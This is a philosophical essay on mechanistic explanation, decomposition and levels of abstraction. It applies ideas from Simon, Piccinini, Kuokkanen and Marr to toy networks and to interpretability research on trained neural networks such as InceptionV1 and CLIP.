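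Causal connections can run in series, in parallel or in a loop. In a series, each part acts on the next, so one break stops the whole chain. Parts in parallel work side by side, as h1 and h2 do, and sometimes one can make up for the loss of another, as one kidney can for the other. In a feedback loop, a part's output eventually affects that same part.

The exclusive-or network has no feedback, but a single unit can show what feedback does if it has a threshold of 0.5 and sends its output back to itself at the next step. If this connection has a weight of +1, a momentary input of 1 turns the unit on and it stays on, so it stores a record of the input. If the weight is −1 and the input stays at 1, the unit turns on and then alternates between off and on at each step. In both cases, the unit's output depends on its previous state as well as its current input.

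*Towards Mechanism 2.0* (Levy and Bechtel, 2016) describes a classical picture of mechanisms as lasting parts in a fixed configuration, which mostly work in sequence or in branches. *Mechanism and Biological Explanation* (Bechtel, 2011) argues that this picture cannot explain how living things maintain themselves as systems distinct from their surroundings. That capacity depends on cycles, including positive and negative feedback. Cycles can produce behaviour that is hard to foresee from a step-by-step description. When they do, researchers need mathematical models to work out what the parts do together.

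### Explaining by the pattern of connection

If arrangement matters so much, an explanation may sometimes be able to describe it and say very little about the parts. Levy and Bechtel (2013), in *Abstraction and the Organization of Mechanisms*, defend this idea for patterns of causal connection. They draw on research into network motifs, small patterns of connection that occur much more often in a network than in randomised networks.

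The feedforward loop is a common motif in gene regulation. A gene X regulates a gene Y, and X and Y jointly regulate a gene Z. Suppose X activates Y, Y takes three minutes to build up, and Z is active only when both X and Y are. If a signal turns X on for two minutes, X goes off before Y is ready, so Z never starts. If the signal lasts ten minutes, Z starts after three and stops as soon as X goes off. The loop therefore filters out brief signals, and it delays the response to the start of a longer signal but not to its end, which biologists call a sign-sensitive delay.

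The idea that the loop could work this way came from mathematical models and simulations. Mangan, Zaslaver and Alon then tested it in *The coherent feedforward loop serves as a sign-sensitive delay element* (2003) on the genes that let the bacterium *E. coli* use the sugar arabinose, and found the delay. The explanation doesn't mention what X, Y and Z are made of, so it would be the same for other genes, or for three artificial units with the same connections and a slow Y.

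But the explanation needs more than a diagram of which parts act on which. If either X or Y is enough to activate Z, Z starts at once and stops late, because Y takes time to disappear. If X activates Z and Y represses it, Z starts and Y then cuts it back, which produces a pulse. The slow signal from h2 made the exclusive-or network flash on for the same reason. *Nonlinear delay differential equations and their application to modeling biological network motifs* (2021) attributes the loop's main behaviours to the difference in delay between the two routes to Z and to the rule by which Z combines its inputs. Levy and Bechtel's claim therefore holds only if the description of the pattern includes this rule and the signs and speeds of the connections.

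Even the signs of the interactions can be uncertain. *A meta-analysis of Boolean network models reveals design principles* (2024) covers 122 models of gene regulation, and its counts of feedforward loops include some of unknown type because one gene activates another under some conditions and represses it under others. Knowing what a loop can do, or that it is common, also does not establish that it has a function. *The Dynamics of Inducible Genetic Circuits* (2026) treats the biological importance of the delay as a hypothesis, although it cites evidence that loops whose two routes push Z in the same direction make gene activity less noisy.

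### Nearly decomposable systems

A feedforward loop usually sits inside a much larger network, and treating it as a unit assumes that the rest of the network interferes with it only a little. The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon gave this assumption a precise form. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, calls a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its subsystems are weak compared with those inside them, but not negligible. He claims that such a system has two properties:

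- In the short run, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others.
- In the long run, each subsystem depends on the others only in an aggregate way.

His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. The walls between rooms insulate well, but the thin partitions between cubicles within each room insulate badly. Rooms A and B have two cubicles each. The following matrix uses invented numbers, and each entry is the rate at which one cubicle warms another, in degrees per hour for each degree of difference between them. Cubicles that don't share a wall have a rate of 0.

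| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | – | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| A2 | 1 | – | 0 | 0.01 |
| B1 | 0.01 | 0 | – | 1 |
| B2 | 0 | 0.01 | 1 | – |

The large numbers form two blocks along the diagonal, one for each room. In this example, the cubicles start at 30 and 20 degrees in room A and at 20 and 10 degrees in room B. The difference between cubicles in the same room shrinks in proportion to e^(−2t), where t is the time in hours, while the difference between the rooms' averages shrinks in proportion to e^(−0.02t). After three hours, the cubicles in each room differ by less than 0.03 degrees, but room A is at about 24.7 degrees and room B at about 15.3. The rooms take about eight days to come within 0.2 degrees of each other. During that time, one thermometer per room is enough to predict how the temperatures will change.

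*The Organization of Complex Systems* (Simon 1977, first published in 1973) describes such systems as loosely coupled in two directions. Loose horizontal coupling means that subsystems at the same level can each operate independently of the details of the others, as the two rooms do in the first few hours. Loose vertical coupling means that the larger system's behaviour does not depend on the detailed, faster changes inside its subsystems. For example, the heat flow between the rooms depends on their average temperatures and hardly at all on which cubicle was warmer at the start.

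If every 0.01 in the matrix is replaced with 1, the walls between rooms conduct heat as well as the partitions do. The difference between rooms then shrinks as fast as the difference between cubicles, so there is no period in which each room has settled at its own temperature. The cubicles are still components in the process that evens out the temperature, but nothing is gained by grouping them into rooms. Whether there is a useful level between the cubicles and the building depends on how strongly the cubicles interact across the walls. A system can have parts without any intermediate level of organisation, as in a regular grid of identical units that all interact equally with their neighbours.

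Simon also argued that we should expect nearly decomposable systems to be common. He imagines two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who build watches of 1,000 parts, and whose unfinished assemblies fall apart whenever a customer interrupts them. Tempus builds each watch in one go, while Hora first builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts. If the chance of an interruption is 1 in 100 for each part added, Tempus finishes only 44 of every million watches he starts, while Hora finishes nine out of ten subassemblies. After allowing for the larger number of assemblies Hora has to complete, Simon calculates that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. He concludes that the complex systems we find will mostly have stable subassemblies, because most others would not have had time to evolve.

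The watchmaker argument does not apply to neural networks without further support, because training adjusts all of a network's weights together and does not have to build finished subassemblies before joining them. A trained network may still be nearly decomposable, but this argument is not a reason to expect it.

The blog post *Simon on complexity* (2013) objects that Simon's 1962 account leaves out non-linearity. In a non-linear system, a small difference at the start can lead to a large difference later, which makes it hard to separate the influences of connected subsystems. This is easier when effects are proportional to causes, as in heat flow, than when units have thresholds. For example, if a unit's summed input is 0.49 and its threshold is 0.5, a signal of 1 from the other half of the network turns the unit on, even through a connection with a weight of only 0.02. Small weights between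 two groups of units in a neural network are therefore weak evidence that the groups work independently. One has to check how much the activity of one group changes the activity of the other.

### From separable parts to integrated systems

Scientists often start by assuming that a system is at least nearly decomposable. In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), William Bechtel and Robert Richardson describe how scientists who make this assumption break the activity of the whole into simpler operations (decomposition) and assign each operation to a part of the system (localisation). How well this works depends on the system. At one extreme, each part behaves as it would alone, so scientists can study the parts one at a time. Nearly decomposable systems fall between this extreme and integrated systems, in which the organisation of the whole largely determines what each part does.

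The biologist Richard Levins drew a similar distinction in 1970, and Wimsatt takes it up. In what Levins calls a composed system, such as an engineer's circuit, the connections determine what the whole does, but we can learn everything about each part by studying it alone. In an evolved system, the subsystems have developed together, and it may be hard even to decide what they are. The exclusive-or network is a composed system, because the unit h1 computes OR whether or not h2 and y exist.

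Two units that inhibit each other are harder to understand separately. In one example, unit a receives x1 with a weight of +1 and the output of unit b with a weight of −1. Unit b receives x2 and the output of a with the same weights, and both units have a threshold of 0.5. On its own, a copies x1. When the units are connected, the one whose input comes on first turns on and keeps the other off, even after the other's input comes on. When both inputs are on, a's output therefore indicates which came on first. Studying a alone could not reveal this, because it depends on the connections in both directions.

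Decomposition is less informative when units are integrated, but it is still useful. We can predict what the pair will do from the rule for each unit and the connections between them, though we can't attribute the pair's ability to either unit alone. For evolved systems, Wimsatt recommends using several partial descriptions that divide the same system into different parts, then working out how the parts in one description affect those in another.

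### Parts whose job depends on context

Localisation also becomes difficult when a part does different things on different occasions. Daniel Burnston (2016), in *A contextualist approach to functional localization in the brain*, argues that this is common in the brain. A standard example is the visual area MT, which neuroscientists long described as detecting motion. Its cells also respond to depth, and what they contribute varies with what the animal sees. Burnston argues that localisation is still possible in such cases, though many philosophers and scientists have assumed that it isn't, because a claim about a part's function should hold in every context. Researchers can describe what an area does in particular contexts and distinguish it from other areas by the whole pattern across contexts, but they give up on finding one description that always applies.

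Some variation of this kind disappears when the system is described in more detail. In the exclusive-or network, turning x1 on turns y on if x2 is 0, and turns y off if x2 is 1. Someone who knew only the inputs and the output would correctly conclude that the effect of x1 depends on context. But h1, h2 and y each follow one rule in every context, and their connections explain why the effect of x1 reverses. An opponent of Burnston could hope that areas such as MT also consist of smaller parts with fixed roles. But if those parts are themselves strongly coupled, as units a and b are, their contributions may vary with context too.

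### Do equations describe the organisation?

When parts are strongly coupled, scientists often describe the system with equations for how it changes over time. Philosophers disagree about whether such equations explain anything by themselves. Anthony Chemero and Michael Silberstein hold that they can, even if their variables do not refer to parts of a mechanism. Carl Craver and David Kaplan reply that an equation explains only to the extent that its variables correspond to components, activities or organisational features of a mechanism, and its mathematical dependencies correspond to causal relations among the components.

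Lyre proposes that the two sides often describe the same thing, because the equations describe how the underlying mechanism is organised. One of his examples is James Watt's governor, a device that keeps a steam engine at a constant speed. As the engine speeds up, two weighted arms swing outwards and close the throttle. The governor's equations depend mainly on the angle of the arms, which is a spatial relation between parts and also has a causal role, since it controls the throttle.

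A harder case is the model of finger movements that Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz published in 1985. People who move both index fingers rhythmically can do so symmetrically or in alternation. When they speed up past a certain point, only the symmetrical pattern remains stable. The model describes this with one equation:

dφ/dt = −sin φ − 2k sin 2φ

Here φ is the phase difference between the fingers, which is 0 for the symmetrical pattern and 180 degrees for the alternating one, and k gets smaller as the movement gets faster. At both values of φ the right-hand side is 0, so either pattern can persist if nothing disturbs it. A pattern is stable if a small deviation d from it shrinks. Near the symmetrical pattern, d changes at a rate of about −(1 + 4k)d, so it always shrinks. Near the alternating pattern, the rate is about (1 − 4k)d, so d shrinks only if k is greater than 1/4.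 Once the fingers move fast enough for k to fall below 1/4, any small disturbance grows and the alternating pattern breaks down.

Craver and Kaplan regard the phase difference as a feature of the behaviour to be explained, not of the mechanism behind it. Lyre answers that it is a feature of both, because the mechanism's components include the fingers, or their bones and muscles, and the phase difference is a relation between them.

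We can assess this answer using the exclusive-or network. The formula y = x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2 gives the right output for all four inputs, but it is true of every network that computes exclusive-or, whatever its internal connections. The rule that y comes on when h1 − h2 exceeds 0.5 describes how the parts of this network are connected. The governor's equations are like this rule, because the angle of the arms is one of the steps by which the device controls the engine. The finger equation seems closer to the formula, because it specifies how the phase difference changes but not which nerves or muscles link the two hands, and many different links could produce the same equation. Lyre acknowledges that, as far as he knows, nobody has a complete mechanistic model of these movements.

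Lyre also limits his thesis to equations that pick out causally relevant relations. The restricted thesis is hard to deny, but it leaves open how many of the equations scientists use pick out such relations. He suspects that most do, but doesn't argue for this in detail.

An equation that does not specify the mechanism can still help researchers find it. To model how patterns form in developing organisms, Alfred Gierer and Hans Meinhardt assumed a substance that promotes its own production over short distances and an inhibitor that acts over longer ones. By varying the constants in their equations, they and later modellers derived fairly precise predictions about what the molecular mechanisms had to be like. Lyre thinks it would have been almost impossible to find the general principle by starting from the molecules.

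## Two kinds of abstraction in computational explanation

Computational descriptions leave out what a system is made of. For example, the statement that h2 computes AND is compatible with h2 being a nerve cell, a group of transistors or a number in a computer's memory. Mechanistic explanations normally specify what the parts are and how they act on one another, and philosophers disagree about how the two kinds of account fit together. This disagreement matters for neural networks because people almost always describe them computationally.

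### Piccinini's mechanistic account

In a 2015 book, Gualtiero Piccinini combines the two by treating computational explanation as a kind of mechanistic explanation. On his account, a physical system computes if it is a mechanism with the function of manipulating medium-independent vehicles according to a rule.

A vehicle is a variable, such as the state of a switch, or one of the values that the variable can take. It is medium-independent if it is defined only by the states it can take, not by the material that realises them. A bit, for example, needs two stable and distinguishable states, which a transistor, a vacuum tube or a domino can supply. The rule maps inputs, sometimes together with internal states, to outputs, and the system need not contain a statement of it. "Function" here means what something is for, so a heart has the function of pumping blood, whereas a galaxy has no function.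 This condition stops rocks and weather systems from counting as computers, even though scientists can model them on computers.

Many things can be made of different materials without being medium-independent. Fuentes (2024), in *Computational systems as higher-order mechanisms*, repeats Piccinini's example of a mousetrap, which can work with a spring or with a laser that triggers a falling cage, but whose input has to be a mouse. A device that raises one number to the power of another can use any material with enough distinguishable states for its inputs and outputs.

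Maley objects to this criterion in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*. As Fuentes reports the argument, if responding to only a few aspects of the input were enough for computing, a cylinder lock would compute, because it responds only to the shape of a key. If a system must instead follow a rule that is already medium-independent, brains may not compute, because neural processes do not seem to follow such rules. One could reply that a lock, like a mousetrap, has a job that involves particular physical things, since it has to hold something shut. But medium-independence has to be a feature of kinds, such as "AND gate", and not of individual devices, because an individual electronic gate also accepts only voltages and not dominoes.

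In Piccinini's account, computing systems form a hierarchy. The arithmetic logic unit, the part of a processor that does arithmetic, consists of Boolean circuits. These circuits consist of logic gates, which in ordinary computers consist of transistors. The exclusive-or network could be a small Boolean circuit, with its three units as gates. Computational analysis stops at the gates because, in Piccinini's view, a single transistor does not compute anything, but mechanistic analysis can continue into the transistors and wires.

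### Three problems for the account

Daniel Hutto and colleagues raised the abstraction problem. Philosophers often call something abstract if it has no place in space and time and no causal powers, as many believe of numbers. If bits are abstract in this sense, no physical process can act on them. Kersten (2024), in *An idealised account of mechanistic computation*, illustrates the problem with Piccinini and Sonya Bahar's claim that neurons compute with trains of electrical pulses, and that only the rate and timing of the pulses matter. Hutto and colleagues do not see how a concrete process in a neuron could manipulate something so abstract.

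Jesse Kuokkanen and Anna-Mari Rusanen replied in 2018 that "abstract" is harmless here because it means only that a description leaves out information. The thing described can still be physical. A neuron's firing rate has effects in the brain, even if a description of the rate omits the neuron's chemistry.

Kersten then raised the generality problem. An abstract description should apply exactly as widely as the phenomenon it describes, and researchers need a way to check this. One method is to compare many cases. For example, if rats make the same kinds of navigational error in several mazes, this may reveal something general about their spatial memory. Kersten argued that this method ranks phenomena by mechanistic level, so navigation counts as more general than memory, which is one of its components. The method cannot compare a bit with a voltage because neither is a component of the other.

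The hierarchy problem comes from Elber-Dorozko and Shagrir, in *Integrating computation into the mechanistic hierarchy in the cognitive and neural sciences*. They ask whether there is one hierarchy, with computational and physical properties together at every level, or two hierarchies connected by implementation. Suppose that in a circuit, 0 to 5 volts counts as the digit 0 and 5 to 10 volts as the digit 1. The circuit has computing components, such as gates that process digits, and physical components at various voltages. The voltages implement the digits but are not parts of them.

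### Wide levels

Kuokkanen proposes to solve all three problems by distinguishing vertical from horizontal abstraction. Piccinini compares a computational description to calling a laptop "a Dell Latitude" without listing its components, circuits or atoms. Kuokkanen thinks this comparison obscures the distinction. The laptop's name is a vertical abstraction because it omits the lower levels. Describing a transistor as on or off is a horizontal abstraction because it omits the size, colour and weight of that same transistor. Most real descriptions involve both, but Kuokkanen argues that horizontal abstraction is the crucial step from a physical description to a computational one.

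On this view, every mechanistic level includes a range of descriptions, from one with full physical detail to one of medium-independent properties alone. The following table applies this idea to an exclusive-or network built from transistors.

| Level | Physical end | Medium-independent end |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | A circuit with two input wires and one output wire | Computes exclusive-or |
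| Components | Three groups of connected transistors | An OR gate, an AND gate and a combining gate |
| Their components | Transistors and wires | Transistor states implement bits, but no transistor computes |

Going down the table divides a whole into parts, while going from left to right leaves out physical detail about the same things. Both columns describe the same circuit, so there is only one hierarchy. The circuit manipulates bits by manipulating voltages, so it doesn't need to act on anything outside space and time.

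"General" also has two meanings. The description "computes exclusive-or" is general because vertical abstraction lets it fit many arrangements of components, whereas horizontal abstraction lets "AND gate" apply to transistors, vacuum tubes and dominoes. Kuokkanen says that Kersten's argument covers only vertical generality.

### Why a voltage is not part of a bit

Constitution relates different rows of the table. For example, the AND gate is part of the network, and a transistor is part of the circuit that implements the gate. Implementation relates descriptions in the same row, such as those of the AND gate and its circuit. Neither is part of the other, and a transistor's state is not part of the bit it implements.

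Explaining an AND gate by its transistors therefore takes two steps. The first is to put the physical detail back, moving left from the gate to the circuit. *No computation without implementation?* (Kuokkanen 2022) calls this "horizontal de-abstraction". The second is to move down from the circuit to its transistors. Someone who treats the two steps as one will wonder how voltages could be parts of digits.

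A reviewer doubted that horizontal and vertical abstraction are separate. Suppose a description includes four components, X1 to X4, and we treat X2 and X3 as a single component, X5, ignoring how they interact. The new description gives less detail about the same level, so the abstraction looks horizontal. But X2 and X3 are parts of X5, so omitting them also looks vertical.

Kuokkanen answers that it depends on what X5 is. If X5 is only a placeholder for X2 and X3 taken together, it is not a mechanism, and nobody should try to decompose it. If X5 is a mechanism that does the relevant work, it belongs at the same level as X1 and X4, while X2 and X3 belong one level lower, and it was a mistake to put all four at one level in the original description.

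This reply works once we know whether X5 is a mechanism, but that can be hard to decide. In the exclusive-or network, h1 and h2 together count the inputs that are on. Neither unit is on when the count is 0, only h1 is on when it is 1, and both are on when it is 2. If we merge them into a "counter", it has a job that neither unit has alone, which suggests that it is a mechanism. But the two units do not affect each other and each adds the same amount to the count, so the counter may be a mere aggregate. Researchers who group the units of a trained network face the same question, often before they know enough to answer it.

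### From voltages to ones and zeros

Kuokkanen himself raises a more serious difficulty. If we leave out a transistor's size, colour and weight, we still have an electrical current, which is physical. To get from the current to the number 1, someone has to adopt a rule, for example that a current between two stated values counts as 1. Such a rule maps physical states to mathematical ones, so the single hierarchy seems to split into two, connected by the mapping.

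A simple device shows how much depends on the rule. Its output voltage is high when both inputs are high, and low otherwise.

| Input voltages | Output voltage | Digits if high is 1 | Digits if low is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

A device whose output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high is an AND gate if high counts as 1 and an OR gate if low counts as 1. We cannot decide between the two by leaving out more physical detail. Likewise, if we swap 0 and 1 throughout a circuit for exclusive-or, it computes whether its two inputs are the same.

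Kersten agrees that omission is not enough, and concludes that a computational description is an idealisation. On the definitions he takes from the philosopher Demetris Portides, abstracting means attending to some features of a system as if the others were absent, as when a physicist ignores what a moving body is made of. Idealising means choosing how to modify the features that remain, as when population geneticists treat a finite population as infinite to exclude certain effects of chance. Similarly, an engineer first picks out the states of a transistor and then uses the theory of computation to treat them as the values 1 and 0.

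Kersten also argues that a mapping rule makes computation depend on the observer's choice, since nothing in principle restricts which rule an observer adopts. He thinks his own view avoids this because it requires the physical system to have the right properties. For example, a transistor without two stable states cannot hold a bit, regardless of how an observer chooses to describe it.

This is a constraint, but it doesn't determine which of the two states is 1, so the device in the table can still be an AND gate or an OR gate. Kersten mentions a related argument by Oron Shagrir but sets it aside because he takes it to concern which computation a system performs, not whether it performs one. The first question is the one that matters to anyone who wants to know what a particular network computes. Kersten also says that his account secures the same objectivity as Kuokkanen's.

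A device's purpose may not settle the question. In response to a proposal of this sort, Kuokkanen argues that a function stated in mathematical terms does not determine which physical properties implement it. In some cases, the purpose does not even determine a single mathematical function. A circuit that controls a staircase light does its job equally well whether we say it computes exclusive-or or sameness.

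### One hierarchy or two?

Elber-Dorozko and Shagrir look for evidence in research on how animals learn from rewards. A model called Q-learning estimates the value of each action and, after each reward, moves the estimate part of the way towards that reward. If the estimate is 4 and the reward is 10, the error is 6, and a learning rate of 0.5 raises the estimate to 7. Neuroscientists have linked the estimates to the striatum, a region deep in the brain, and the error to dopamine neurons in the midbrain.

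Some of this research fits the picture of two hierarchies. Scientists have analysed the algorithm without considering brains, and have studied the relevant brain regions without considering the algorithm. They have also searched for the neural basis of the learning rate without first establishing where the brain performs the larger calculation that uses it. If they were dividing a physical mechanism into parts, we would expect them to locate the whole first.

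Other findings suggest a single hierarchy, because facts about the brain help researchers choose between computational models. For example, in a rival to Q-learning, the animal directly adjusts its tendency to choose each action without estimating values. Evidence that striatal neurons represent the expected reward of each action supports Q-learning.

Elber-Dorozko and Shagrir conclude that both pictures are still possible. They more confidently reject the idea that a computational model is merely a partial description of its implementation. Neuroscientists typically say their findings show how the brain implements the model, and they do not treat the model as redundant afterwards.

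They also think two hierarchies fit better with the idea that different physical systems can perform the same cognitive process. Kuokkanen replies that one sparse description can apply to many systems even within a single hierarchy. He adds that ignorance is only one reason to leave out detail. Scientists also do it to make a problem manageable or capture something general, and these reasons remain when they know all the details.

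Some philosophers deny that medium-independent descriptions are mechanistic. Coelho Mollo's *Functional individuation, mechanistic implementation* (2017) argues that such descriptions place too few constraints on a system's structure. On this view, the functional description determines which computation a system performs, and the mechanism determines how the system implements it.

Fuentes defends medium-independent mechanisms, which he calls higher-order mechanisms, and regards the choice between one hierarchy and two as a false dilemma. His example is a half-adder, a circuit that adds two binary digits. The exclusive-or network becomes a half-adder if we read h2 as well as y, because y gives the last digit of the sum and h2 gives the digit to carry. For 1 + 1, h2 is 1 and y is 0, giving "10", which is two in binary.

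Engineers can build a half-adder from transistors or from vacuum tubes. According to Fuentes, we can work out the arrangement of gates from either circuit, but we cannot work out the circuit from the gates. The gate description covers more systems, so the computational hierarchy is not identical with any one physical hierarchy. But the two are not fully separate, because at least one physical system must be able to carry out any physical computation. Fuentes's claim that the circuit determines the gates holds only after someone has decided which voltage counts as 1, since the same device can be an AND gate or an OR gate depending on that choice.

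The same computation can occur at more than one mechanistic level at once. In Conway's Game of Life, the cells of a grid turn on or off according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. A certain pattern of 2,048 by 2,048 cells behaves like one giant cell, following the same rule once every 35,328 steps. A grid of these patterns runs the Game of Life at two mechanistic levels, and repeating the construction would add more.

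Fuentes also limits what can count as a component in a higher-order mechanism. An explanation has to use basic components shared by a whole class of systems, such as logic gates for digital circuits, or neurons and weighted connections for neural networks, with "neuron" defined independently of biology. "This circuit computes exclusive-or" includes no components, so Fuentes thinks it describes the phenomenon but doesn't explain it.

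### Where Marr's three levels fit

David Marr distinguished three levels of analysis. The computational level specifies what an information-processing system computes and why this suits the task. The level of representation and algorithm specifies how the system encodes information and what steps it follows. The implementation level specifies how physical components realise both. A cash register, for example, computes addition. It could do so with Arabic numerals, adding the rightmost digits first and carrying when a sum exceeds 9, and it could perform these steps with gears or electronics.

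Kuokkanen suggests a rough way to place Marr's levels among mechanistic levels. At every mechanistic level, implementation is at the physical end and representations are at the medium-independent end. The function the system computes is also at the medium-independent end, but at the top of the hierarchy, because it describes what the whole system does rather than what its components do.

The question of why the system computes that function is harder to classify. Nothing inside a cash register explains why a shop needs to add prices. Kersten borrows Marcin Miłkowski's distinction between the isolated level of analysis, which covers a mechanism's inner workings, and the contextual level, which covers its role in its surroundings.

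Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, apply Marr's approach to the study of AI models. They call levels of explanation, levels of abstraction and levels of physical organisation "orthogonal", meaning that a choice about one does not settle the others. Someone who studies single neurons, for instance, still has to choose whether to describe what a neuron computes, how it computes it or what realises the computation.

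The exclusive-or network supports this claim, because Marr's questions apply to h2 as well as to the whole network. The unit h2 computes AND by adding two numbers and comparing the sum with 1.5, and in a hardware version a group of transistors carries out these steps. Marr's computational level is therefore the top level only relative to the system under study.

### One unit described in three ways

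A unit in a network that runs on an ordinary computer has at least three descriptions. As arithmetic, it is a weighted sum followed by a simple function. As code, it is the same calculation with floating-point numbers, which approximate real numbers using a fixed number of bits. As chip activity, it is a pattern of voltages in memory and in the circuits that multiply and add.

The arithmetic is not just the code with details left out, because the two can disagree. This is a reason to doubt that these are three points on one wide level, with the arithmetic at the medium-independent end. In the common 16-bit format, the numbers just above 2,048 go up in steps of 2, so 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048. Suppose a unit adds 2,048, 1 and 1, and turns on if the sum exceeds 2,048. In exact arithmetic the sum is 2,050, so the unit turns on. If the program adds from left to right and rounds after each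 step, it gets 2,048 and the unit stays off, but if it adds the two 1s first, it gets 2,050 and the unit turns on.

The arithmetic description treats rounded numbers as if they were exact, so it is an idealisation in Kersten's sense. The rounding error is usually too small to matter, but when it changes the output, only a description that includes the number format and the order of addition can explain why.

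The relation between the code and the chip raises a different problem. A transistor that holds a bit is a single object, so we can describe it more abstractly by leaving out details such as its colour. A unit in a large network usually has no dedicated part of the chip, because the same circuits do the multiplication for many units and the unit's activation can move between places in memory. To describe the unit, we have to specify which voltages, at which places and times, correspond to it, and we can't do that just by leaving out details about any one circuit. The mapping rule is clearly needed here, which favours two hierarchies over one.

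The shared circuits also help to settle where computational decomposition stops. In Piccinini's account, it stops at components whose own parts do not compute. A neural network's decomposition stops at its units, or at the multiplications and additions inside them. The circuits that do the multiplying contain logic gates, which do compute, but a circuit that thousands of units share is not part of any one unit. The gates are parts of the computer that implements the network. The same network built from analogue electronics, in which currents add up where wires meet, would have the same units and connections but might contain no logic gates.

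The word "implementation" can therefore cause confusion when people apply Marr's levels to AI. Vilas and colleagues use it for the neurons, circuits and modules of a network, which they call a virtual substrate. In Kuokkanen's terms, these are already at the medium-independent end, and the chip would be at the physical end.

### Levels that engineers designed

Computers have orderly levels because engineers designed them that way. Engineers make sure that small electrical disturbances do not turn a 0 into a 1, so programmers can usually ignore the electronics. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta warns against assuming that brains have levels of the same kind. She argues that the idea of a separate computational level in the brain depends heavily on comparisons with computers and other artefacts, and that these comparisons neglect important differences between machines and organisms. Elber-Dorozko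 and Shagrir also acknowledge that a computer's hierarchies might result from its design, so they take their main example from neuroscience.

This warning applies to only part of a trained network. Engineers designed the number format, the circuits and the arithmetic of each unit, so we can usually ignore the chip when explaining what the network does. They also chose how many layers it has and how these connect. But nobody designed the jobs the units come to do during training. The exclusive-or network has a level of OR and AND between the whole function and the arithmetic because somebody chose its weights by hand. For a trained network, researchers have to find out whether such a level exists.

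## Which parts and levels a trained network has

The layers of a trained network are stages in a causal sequence. A unit in layer 3 can cause a unit in layer 7 to respond, but it is not part of that unit, so layers are not levels in the mechanistic sense. They look like levels because engineers number them from the input onwards, diagrams show them stacked, and people call the features that later layers represent "higher-level". Rabiza lists layers among a network's components and describes image recognisers as multilevel hierarchies, in which simple operations, repeated through the layers, add up to the classification of a whole image.

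### Layers are not levels

In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues studied InceptionV1, a network trained to classify photographs. They found some units that respond to windows, some to wheels and some to car bodies, although nobody trained the network to recognise any of these separately. These units feed a unit in a later layer that responds to cars. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) uses this finding as an example of how networks form concepts.

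*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the content of a representation, which is what it represents, from its vehicle, which is the internal state that represents it. The wheel unit and the car unit are vehicles related as cause and effect, even though the wheels and cars they represent are related as part and whole. Confusing content with vehicle can lead someone to mistake the wheel unit for a part of the car unit.

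An experiment can distinguish the two relations. A researcher can change the wheel unit while holding the car unit at a fixed value, or delete the wheel unit and leave the car unit in place with all its other connections. If the wheel unit were part of the car unit, deleting it would remove a piece of the car unit. The wheel unit is instead part of the circuit that detects cars, which consists of the window, wheel, body and car units and the connections among them. Both the wheel unit and the car unit are one level below that circuit, although the car unit acts later.

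Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a similar point in a footnote. A feature in a late layer may be more abstract than one in an early layer because of what it represents. But in another sense all features are low-level, because circuits are built from them.

A layer can still be a component, because it is part of the network and removing it may change what the network does. If layers are components, they are all on one level, directly below the network. But they are unusual subsystems, because the parts of Simon's nearly decomposable systems interact strongly within a subsystem and weakly between subsystems, whereas the units in a plain feedforward network connect only to units in other layers. We can tell from a unit's layer when it acts, but not much about which other units it works with.

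### Units and attention heads

The program that defines a network specifies its units, so the difficulty is finding out what each one does. Researchers look for the inputs that activate a unit most strongly, or use feature visualisation to generate an image that activates it as much as possible. They then ablate the unit to see whether the network's behaviour changes.

For some units this works well, as with the wheel unit. Many others are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several, often unrelated concepts (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025, *Unboxing the Black Box*). Olah and colleagues found examples in InceptionV1, where the network spreads what the car unit has detected over several units in the next layer, most of which mainly detect dogs. Someone searching that layer unit by unit would not find one dedicated to cars.

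The program also specifies a transformer's attention heads. Each head belongs to one layer, and researchers study it by recording which positions it takes information from and by ablating it. Williams and colleagues note that heads, like units, often have no single meaningful role. One head may do different jobs on different texts, much as the visual area MT responds to both motion and depth, and several heads may share one job. The engineers' divisions of the network are therefore real, but they may cut across those that training produced.

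### Circuits and how researchers find them

Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, stress that circuits are part of the structure a network learns. The program contains no list of them, and Kästner and Crook argue that finding them takes a different kind of research from most work on explainable AI. Most of that work follows what they call a divide-and-conquer strategy, in which each method answers one question for one kind of user. For example, LIME fits a simple model to a classifier's behaviour to highlight which input features mattered for one decision. Kästner and Crook think that no number of such answers adds up to an understanding of how the system works. They recommend the coordinated strategies of the life sciences, in which researchers combine many techniques, test rival hypotheses and build on each other's results.

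Their short example is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. A method that highlights the label as important doesn't explain why CLIP relies on the label and ignores the fruit. Researchers studying the model's internals found units in late layers that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, so a label can activate the same units as the object. This finding improves our understanding of CLIP and allows predictions about other labels. But the explanation depends on finding one kind of unit, so it is better evidence that looking inside a network is useful than that a whole network can be understood.

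Their longer example is a circuit in InceptionV1 that detects curves, which spans five early layers and has about 50,000 parameters. Olah's team used feature visualisation to sort the units in these layers into families, such as those for lines, colour contrasts and curves. They then traced the connections back from the curve units to the input. Detectors for simple edges and stripes feed detectors for short lines, which feed detectors for longer lines and rough curves, and these feed the curve units.

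The team also considered whether the units detect particular curved objects rather than curves in general. They generated artificial images of curves, and the units responded regardless of the curve's colour or whether the shape was filled in. Finally, one researcher set the weights of an empty network by hand, using the description of the circuit. The handmade detectors responded to test images much as the trained ones did.

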